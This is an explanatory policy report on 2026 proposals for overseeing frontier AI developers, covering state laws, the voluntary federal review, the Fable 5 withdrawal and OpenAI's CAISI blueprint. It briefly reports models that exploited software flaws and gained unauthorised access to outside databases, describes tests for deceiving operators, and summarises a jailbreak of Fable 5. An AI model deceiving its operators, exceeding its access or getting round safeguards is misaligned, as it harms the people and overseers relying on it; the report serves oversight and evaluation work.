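# Proposals for Overseeing Frontier AI Developers: Funding, Pre-Release Review and Governing Boards

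## What an oversight design has to settle

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Congress has passed no law requiring these companies to let an outsider examine a model before release. In 2026, the White House, members of Congress, outside experts and the companies themselves published designs for bodies that would carry out voluntary or compulsory examinations.

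Recent incidents explain much of the interest in oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, points to models that found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report also says that legislators risk locking in bad policy if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait.

### Where the frontier begins

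"Most capable" is a poor statutory definition of a frontier model, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. Legislators have therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, calls compute a workable proxy but wants definitions that change over time and account for capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first of the state frontier laws, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training that adapt an existing model. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

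A developer can tell in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold. But as training methods improve, a later model can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay under the threshold. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), describes the resulting trade-off between burdening fairly harmless models with a broad definition and missing dangerous ones with a narrow one. California's legislators conceded part of this in the bill, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation.

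### Testing, auditing, standard-setting and licensing

In a pre-release evaluation, testers give a model tasks before its public release to check for abilities that could cause harm in the wrong hands. They might ask it to find a flaw in real software and write the code to exploit it, or to solve the practical problems of growing a pathogen. They might also put it in a situation where deceiving its operators would help it finish a job, and watch what it does. They usually also try to defeat the model's safeguards, since a dangerous ability matters less if ordinary users cannot access it. The testers then compare the results with thresholds set beforehand.

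Tests of frontier models give less solid results than crash tests. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it can no longer be used to tell them apart. Testers often don't report how uncertain their figures are, and if a system changes a month after it is certified, the certificate is weak evidence about the new version. Access is also a problem, because companies grant it at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time.

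An audit checks whether the developer did what the law or its own published safety policy required, such as running the promised tests, securing the model and reporting incidents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this independent check with older rules that rely on documents the developer writes about itself. However, a developer with an undemanding safety policy can pass a compliance audit by following that policy.

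Someone first has to set standards for which abilities count as dangerous, which tests are good enough to detect them and what safeguards suffice. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would keep this work separate from evaluation and fund it entirely with money from outside the industry, but would let AI companies fund shared testing equipment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) instead proposes that a government body do the main examination, and accredit and supervise private verifiers that check compliance.

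Under licensing, a developer needs permission to release a model or, in some versions, to train one. Unlike testing, auditing and standard-setting, licensing implies a power to block. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* dates Senator Josh Hawley's guiding principles for AI to June 2023. That September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither plan, and President Biden's executive order that October relied on reports from developers instead.

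A government can also end up with something like licensing without a licensing law. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* said the United States had "started licensing AI releases" after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable model and then lifted the ban on June 30, 2026.

### Three questions for any design

**Who pays, and can they stop paying?** Taxpayers can fund the overseer, or developers can fund it through a legally required levy, voluntary dues, or fees agreed with an evaluator. Whether funders can withdraw matters as much as who they are. Congress can cut an agency's budget, and a company can leave a voluntary body or switch to a more lenient evaluator. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy see the nearest precedent in the credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. Lorica (2026), in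 *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, draws the same lesson and prefers Underwriters Laboratories, the product-safety tester, as a model. But Underwriters Laboratories also charges the manufacturers whose products it tests, so payment by the tested firm cannot fully explain what went wrong with the ratings.

**How long does the review last, and what happens when time runs out?** The review window is the period before release in which an outside body may examine a model. The rule for what happens if the review is unfinished when the window closes may matter more than the window's length, which gets most of the attention. If the developer is then free to release, every delay leaves the evaluators less time, including delays the developer causes by answering slowly. If the model must wait until the review is finished, delays hold up the developer instead, and an understaffed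 or overcautious reviewer can stop a product without finding anything wrong with it.

**Who appoints the people in charge, and who can remove them?** A board may have industry members, who come from or represent the regulated firms, public members, who have no ties to those firms, or both. Industry members know the technology but have a stake in the board's decisions. Public members may lack expertise, and they can lose their independence over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change and pull the board away from its purpose. Boards with either kind of member can be captured, meaning that they serve the firms they oversee, or favor some of those firms over their rivals.

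In a hypothetical case, a developer submits a model on March 1 for a 30-day review. On March 24 the evaluators find that it can break into a test network, and they want three more weeks to learn whether its safeguards would stop an ordinary user from using it to do the same. If the default rule permits release when the 30 days end, the developer can launch on March 31, before the evaluators have an answer. If the rule blocks release until the review is finished, the developer loses customers to its rivals every day and has a strong motive to press the oversight body's director to finish.

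How much pressure a developer can put on an oversight body depends on how the body is funded and who sits on its board. Suppose one developer contributes a third of the budget in voluntary dues, and developers together hold most of the board seats. That developer can threaten the budget on its own and, with the other developers, the director's job. A compulsory levy removes the threat to the budget, but the director's job is still at risk. A board of public members protects the director's job, but the director may still have to lay off testers if the dues stop. If release is allowed by default, even a director with secure funding and a secure job can do little more than publish a warning, perhaps after the launch.

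### FINRA and CAISI

Several of the 2026 designs borrow the idea of a self-regulatory organisation from finance. This is a private body, run and funded wholly or partly by an industry, that sets and enforces rules for that industry, often under a government agency. The idea is attractive for AI because such a body can pay industry salaries and draw on expertise that governments struggle to hire.

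The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Federal law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so they cannot escape its rules or fees by resigning. FINRA writes rules of conduct, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC inspects FINRA and must approve most of its rule changes. A firm or broker that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also remove FINRA's officers and directors for serious misconduct.

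A body that copied FINRA's membership and funding without a counterpart to the SEC would therefore be a different kind of institution. This matters now because The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own such body without government oversight. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy add another difference, which no charter can remove: FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was a national security asset, whereas an AI evaluator with early access to every leading model would routinely hold such information and attract spies.

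The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the nearest thing to a federal examiner today. It evaluates frontier models and sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. CAISI can test and advise, but has no power of its own to block a release. LawAI describes a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, that would move CAISI out of NIST, authorise $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of a system of private auditors. Congress would still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

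### What the states already require

Three states have acted ahead of Congress. California's law, in force since January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their own assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The law defines that risk as a foreseeable contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks by a model, or a model's escape from control. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats most of this wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting a serious incident from California's 15 days to 72 hours, and sets up an oversight office whose costs large developers must share.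 Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), starting on January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). None of the three laws gives an outside body time to review a model before release or the power to block it. In California and New York, a developer may publish the risk summary as late as the day of release. The states leave it to the developer, or to some future federal body, to decide whether the developer's thresholds are sensible and whether a particular model should be released at all.

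In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three laws and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Lawyers disagree about how well the laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see a growing patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. On the core duties, Davis Wright Tremaine's view fits the texts better, since California and New York share whole definitions word for word. The differences are in deadlines, fees and audits.

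The fit matters because a federal law could displace state laws, which is known as preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the Great American AI Act's frontier provisions closely track the state laws, but lists preemption among the reasons the bill's passage is uncertain. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) assesses Senator Maria Cantwell's framework and insists that a federal statute is worth having only if it preempts state laws.

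### Proposals from June to December 2026

The early designs mostly looked to the federal government. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, places OpenAI's blueprint one day after a White House executive order and alongside the Great American AI Act draft. By September, the three leading companies were working on their own standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gave the body's reported working name, SAFA. The FRONTIER Act, which relies on independent evaluators, has also been before Congress, and Anthropic has supplemented its framework with a draft bill.

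| Date (2026) | Proposal or step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | White House executive order on AI innovation and security, the basis for a voluntary federal review | Khan |
| June 2 | OpenAI's blueprint for compulsory evaluation without a power to block | Khan |
| Early June | Great American AI Act draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with private auditors under CAISI | LawAI |
| June | Anthropic's framework, with a power to block | Anthropic |
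| July 14 | Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis's plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body | Council on Foreign Relations |
| July 17 | Bloomberg report that the White House is reviewing a FINRA-style proposal | Council on Foreign Relations |
| July 23 | Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's design, with separate funding for standards and testing infrastructure | Council on Foreign Relations |
| August | Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan for government examination and accredited verifiers | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
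| September | Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's call for companies to coordinate testing and auditing | The Information |
| September 15 | OpenAI's confirmation of work on a joint standards body | The Straits Times |
| September 28 | Report of the SAFA plan | Stan |
| By October 9 | Senator Cantwell's federal framework | Londono |
| December, or early 2027 | The companies' hoped-for launch of SAFA | The Information |

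## The US government's voluntary 30-day review

The federal government's review of frontier models before release is based on an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Donald Trump signed it on June 2, though Khan gives the date as June 1. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. An executive order lets a president direct federal agencies to use powers and money they already have. Under this one, developers can choose whether to take part.

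### What the order provides

The review applies to "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. Agencies must build a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result makes a model "covered". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, decides whether a particular model qualifies after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. Measuring ability directly avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold like California's, but the scheme excludes a model that could help someone grow a pathogen if it is poor at hacking. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

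Three departments had 60 days to design the review: Treasury, War (the renamed Defense Department, acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). The Commerce Department had only a consultative role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. It also does not specify whose staff will run the tests, only that developers give access to "the Federal Government". On June 10, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told Commerce's AI evaluation body, evidently CAISI, to stop publishing its findings on leading models.

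The order provides no new money for the review. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning with whatever money Congress gives them, and developers pay no fee or levy. The reviewers therefore don't depend financially on the firms they review, but the agencies must fund testing from the same budgets as their other work. The review has no governing board. Executive-branch officials run every stage, with no public or industry members, so the White House is better placed than any developer to pressure them.

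Under the order, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before the date on which the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". Fortune (2026) described this less precisely as early access before a model's "broader release". The partners are outside organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. If a developer plans to supply them on September 1, the government can have the model from August 2 at the earliest. The order doesn't specify how long the partners then use the model, and the public usually gets it only after that. The law firm Fenwick, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, therefore warns that the delay to the open market can exceed 30 days. Fenwick adds that an earlier version allowed 90 days, which leaves open whether 30 is enough.

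The review period is a maximum of 30 days, so a developer could offer one week and still comply. The order has no rule for whether a model can be released if the review is unfinished on the last day, or for what happens if the testers find something alarming. Because the review is voluntary, the developer can legally release the model in either case.

The order also states that its review provisions do not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not ban licensing, because a separate clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department used some of that authority ten days after the signing.

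### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and the alarm that followed led to the executive order. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, a later model (Brennan Center, 2026).

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Those controls can apply within the country because the law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably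 check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, says that the worldwide shutdown took ninety minutes and that the government had never used this export authority to control access to an AI model.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic came to understand that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic (2026) later named eight other models that could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, alongside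 the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers.

Anthropic has a strong incentive to play down a flaw, but its claims are specific enough for other testers to check, and the letter contained nothing to counter them.

Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune reported, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

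According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026), the decision came after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. The company had worked with officials to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique. Mythos 5 did not go on general sale. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that selected US organisations were given access after government approval.

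### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' June 25 article *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

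OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened a preview to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and everyone else. The company had accepted the limits because it considered them the surest route to a broad release. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given that release a "green light".

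### The unpublished framework

All this happened before the voluntary framework existed. On August 3 the White House announced that agencies had met their August 1 deadline, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. An official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but reportedly said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

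The participating companies know the details. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to a press account reproduced by the AI Now Institute. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published. Small developers that haven't seen the rules will struggle to plan launches around them.

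Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. In mid-September the government sent it 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order created.

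On October 30 the government refused to release any of it, despite an agreement the two sides had struck in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the government's index of what it withheld, which comes to 30 records and 60 pages:

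- The framework itself is seven pages long and bears the date July 31.
- On legal authority, the government pointed to a single document, a draft executive order from May 24 that includes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- The remaining 28 records are emails and one Commerce letter to AI labs, dated June 25 to September 17. They identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

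To withhold the framework, the government relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets, which protects only properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the document later. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

### The argument over de facto licensing

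Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the voluntary scheme is really a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

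Conner had set out the reasoning at length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority because it sets the standards a model must meet, decides who gets it early and determines when the public may have it. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce forced a rival's best models off the market. Conner sees Commerce's action as an implicit threat to every developer that receives a request.

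Similar criticism has come from the right. A June 26 post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime and treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 restrictions as proof. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to impose compulsory permits, because the order invokes no statute that would support them. That may well be right about the order, but Commerce acted under its export-control powers instead, and Anthropic complied and negotiated.

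The administration argues that a voluntary scheme protects the country without slowing the industry. The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and promises cooperation with companies so that secure technology reaches users quickly. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI.

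The security argument for early access is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first. The government and operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems before attackers have the same tool. This does not require the power to forbid a release. The administration could also set up a voluntary scheme in 60 days, without waiting for Congress. OpenAI described its own limited release as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case.

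Conner's case is stronger for the partner phase than for public release. The index describes officials clearing trusted partners over nearly three months, and the government says it took their names from customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. If a developer needs that clearance before it can supply a customer, the clearance is very like a licence. For public release, the evidence is one compulsory withdrawal and one request that OpenAI could lawfully have refused. Export controls made refusal look dangerous, but OpenAI did not refuse, so nobody knows what the government would have done.

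### No published criteria, no fixed clock and no appeal

Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch but still had to withdraw the model, and it learned the reasons mostly by word of mouth. Published criteria would have given both sides a common standard to refer to in the dispute over the jailbreak, though they would not have ended it. OpenAI could also have checked GPT-5.6 against those criteria.

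Without criteria, outsiders struggle to tell a security judgement from a grudge. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected a grudge, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models. The request to OpenAI and the lifting of the controls after Anthropic agreed to better safeguards both count against that explanation, but neither rules it out. Conner notes that under secret rules an administration could make one party's national committee a trusted partner and exclude the other's without anyone knowing.

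The export controls lasted 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its preview and the reported go-ahead. Both periods were shorter than the order's 30 days, but neither company could count on that when the restrictions began. The 30-day limit applies to the government's early access under the framework, not to how long Commerce may keep export controls in force.

The order offers no appeal, since its final provisions rule out any right enforceable in court. Anthropic bargained its way out in June by offering a new filter and closer cooperation. A company with its resources and connections could do this in under three weeks, but a small developer might have had to accept whatever terms it was offered. The arrangement also served the government poorly. Officials could make a request or issue a directive that took a product away from what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of people,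 but they had no established procedure for anything in between, such as a short hold while testers examined the jailbreak.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the order provides the basic structure of a workable regime but faults the president for not making it compulsory. By mid-July the White House was reviewing a plan for a regulator under the SEC.

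## OpenAI's blueprint: compulsory evaluation without a power to block

OpenAI wants Congress to make federal testing of frontier models compulsory and to put CAISI, rather than the NSA, in charge of it. The plan appears in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. CAISI would examine a model before release and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release it.

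In 2023 OpenAI's Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. By March 2025 the company preferred voluntary reviews, and wanted participating companies to get liability protections and relief from state rules on frontier model security, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The 2026 plan falls between those positions, because it would make the test compulsory but would not let CAISI block a release because of the result.

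### From submission to release

OpenAI would apply the requirement only to "the most capable frontier models" but gives no compute, ability or revenue threshold to identify them. It also wants clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs a fresh evaluation, but leaves policymakers to set those too. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had complained that the White House's classified benchmark was similarly vague. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) quotes him asking, "when do you hit the capability threshold?" Under OpenAI's plan, Congress could at least set that threshold publicly.

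The requirement would begin only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". OpenAI does not set a date or say who would decide that CAISI is ready. If Congress underfunded the agency, compulsory testing might never start.

CAISI would test what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the system the public would use. OpenAI's concerns are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. The White House's review covers only cyberattacks. Security and scientific agencies would lend staff and data to CAISI, which would also have access to classified computers.

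After the tests, CAISI could recommend mitigations, such as a stronger filter. The developer could reject them, but would have to publish the findings and explain its response. OpenAI does not say whether the developer must publish before release, and does not propose an explicit right for CAISI to publish the findings. A developer could therefore release a model first and disclose a bad result later, unless Congress wrote a stricter rule.

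OpenAI asks for a "defined statutory timeline" for the review but does not say how long it should be or when it would start. If CAISI misses the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer may "deploy without penalty". This default release rule favours the developer, and "other constraints" makes it broad. Read literally, it would cover a delay that the developer caused by answering CAISI's questions slowly.

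A review tied to release also misses models that a company uses only internally. The blueprint would therefore require periodic technical assessments by private organisations certified by CAISI. The assessors would report to CAISI and look first at progress towards recursive self-improvement, powerful models in internal use, security and monitoring. These assessments could be more thorough than the pre-release evaluation because they would not have to finish before a release date.

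### Why a civilian evaluator, and why no veto

Lehane's case for CAISI is mostly practical. He told reporters that it already had the necessary testing skills and a working relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE. The federal government also has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match. In July, Lehane (2026) added in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI could help prevent harm, whereas existing policy relies mainly on accountability afterwards. CAISI also has support in Congress. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) calls the experts at CAISI's parent agency a trusted resource for leading AI companies.

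The policy writer Dean Ball gave another reason, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball thinks a civilian agency that tests mostly in the open is unlikely to become a licensing authority, whereas secret testing could easily turn into a permit system.

That protection is weaker than it looks, because denying CAISI a veto does not remove the government's other powers to block, and OpenAI proposes no criteria or appeal for their use. OpenAI also wants CAISI's director to report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official. A warning from CAISI could therefore go straight to the head of the department that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mowshowitz predicted that if a test result were alarming enough, security officials would act whether or not anyone had authorised them to, and the companies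 would cooperate.

OpenAI separates evaluation from approval mainly because it thinks CAISI is too new to do more than evaluate. It wants the agency to build expertise and credibility first and take on new duties gradually. Lehane told reporters in early June that the first steps had to come before anyone could work out the rest, which leaves open a later power to block releases. OpenAI also wants to have several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper" and to protect iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models in stages and learning from their use.

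Altman argued more firmly against approval in Washington that week. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reports that he planned to lobby against any requirement for government permission. The Miami Herald's *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* adds that Commerce's existing tests do not require companies to change their products, and that Altman wanted to keep it that way. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, describes Altman's request as capacity to evaluate models without authority to block them.

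Without a power to block, each lab would still decide when to release its own models, which fits badly with the principle in OpenAI's own document that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab". OpenAI could reply that Congress would set the rules and the public would see the findings. That is a fair answer for moderate risks, where customers and courts can punish a careless developer, but a poor one for a model that could help someone cause mass deaths. Neither publicity nor a lawsuit would undo that harm.

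Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considers the lack of a power to block releases the weakest point in the design. Khan compares the proposed CAISI to a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule attached, but also sees value in not letting a single government censor control releases. Anthropic, by contrast, proposed eight days later that the government be able to block or reverse a release.

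### Money, audits, purchasing and liability

OpenAI asks Congress for "sufficient funding" for CAISI but names no sum. Taxpayers would provide the money, since the plan contains no levy on developers. Khan uses the $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act draft as a guide and expects the shortage to be of staff. Testing a finished model costs far less than training one, but the specialists who design the tests can earn far more in industry, and classified computing facilities are expensive to set up.

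OpenAI would give CAISI hiring powers like those of CHIPS for America, the federal semiconductor programme, and let researchers work in government temporarily. Khan points out that faster hiring does not close the pay gap, and that OpenAI proposes no recusal rules or cooling-off periods. A researcher could leave a developer, help evaluate its next model and then return. CAISI would have a director but no board, and the plan would not protect the director from dismissal.

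Large developers would also hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they had followed the law and their own safety frameworks. Khan objects that the developer would choose and pay its auditor, and suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them. Few firms are qualified to do the work, so OpenAI wants CAISI to support a private assessment industry with grants, but that industry would take years to develop. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks government staff could do the assessments sooner and more independently. That seems right for now, though Khan accepts that a growing number of models could justify using private assessors as well.

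Federal purchasing would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. Agencies would not use frontier systems that "have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation" and, in sensitive settings, would not buy products built on such systems. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable parts of the plan because the government controls its own purchases, but warns that it could limit agencies to a few established suppliers.

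The purchasing rule requires only that an evaluation has taken place, so a model with alarming results would qualify. If CAISI missed its deadline and no other recognised evaluator had tested the model, the developer could sell it to everyone except the federal government. OpenAI does not say whether losing federal customers would count as a "penalty".

On liability, OpenAI wants developers to remain accountable for "severe harms", with no "blanket safe harbors". This is a change from the protections it sought in 2025, although the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower ones. Khan notes that liability usually depends on conduct, such as negligence, while OpenAI refers only to the size of the harm. Congress would still have to decide what standard of care applies, who can sue, and whether compliance with the federal rules is a defence. Mowshowitz doubts that even fines in the billions would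 be enough to enforce the other duties, and wants the government to be able to compel compliance.

### How far the evaluation would bind

Under the default release rule, the evaluation requirement would be weakest when CAISI is busiest. Suppose CAISI can complete only one full evaluation every 30 days, the deadline is 30 days, and three developers submit models in the same week. Two of them could release models that CAISI had examined only partly or not at all. Khan proposes either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

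The text supports Khan's objection, but OpenAI would not start compulsory testing until CAISI had enough capacity. The problem would therefore arise later, if releases became more frequent or Congress cut CAISI's budget. The deadline protects developers from an understaffed agency, and Mowshowitz, who is often critical of OpenAI, found a time-limited evaluation without a veto hard to object to. But a single fixed extension would also end on a known date, so it would protect developers from an indefinite wait almost as well and give CAISI a chance to finish.

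Khan is also right that the blueprint leaves important terms undefined. "Severe risk" determines what developers must evaluate and which whistleblowers the law protects, and "critical safety incident" determines what they must report. Khan cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, as a warning. Four years later, the definition of the incidents that companies had to report was still not settled.

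Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. OpenAI wants Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, and California's law already defines catastrophic risk. Khan accepts that Congress could copy such provisions. Recursive self-improvement and loss of control are much harder, because there is no agreed way to measure either. OpenAI says recursive self-improvement could be the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade.

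OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the measurements with developers, academics, security agencies and foreign partners, using data that the developers supply. Khan thinks this could lead to regulatory capture, because whoever designs the benchmark for self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous. The other partners would reduce the companies' influence, but they would still depend on the companies' data. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent researchers validate them, and keep the final say over their content.

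### Preemption and its timing

OpenAI calls its legislative strategy "reverse federalism". States would pass similar laws, and Congress would turn their common core into a national law that displaces state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the state campaign as a backup that Lehane adopted when the industry's push for federal legislation stalled.

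Lehane argues that conflicting state rules would divert money from safety, especially at small companies, and that states lack the expertise and classified access to judge national security risks. Mowshowitz is open to a deal but fears one in which Congress might weaken the state provisions, or an administration might enforce them selectively or not at all, and states could no longer respond. He would let Congress displace state rules on the matters the federal law covers, such as audits and published frameworks, but not every state law about frontier risk. Khan adds that the phrase "the same frontier safety risks" is so loose that it would lead to years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins.

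Khan's main concern is that the state laws would be gone before the federal system worked. Congress can displace state laws on the day it passes a bill, but evaluation methods, certified assessors and a capable CAISI would take years to build.

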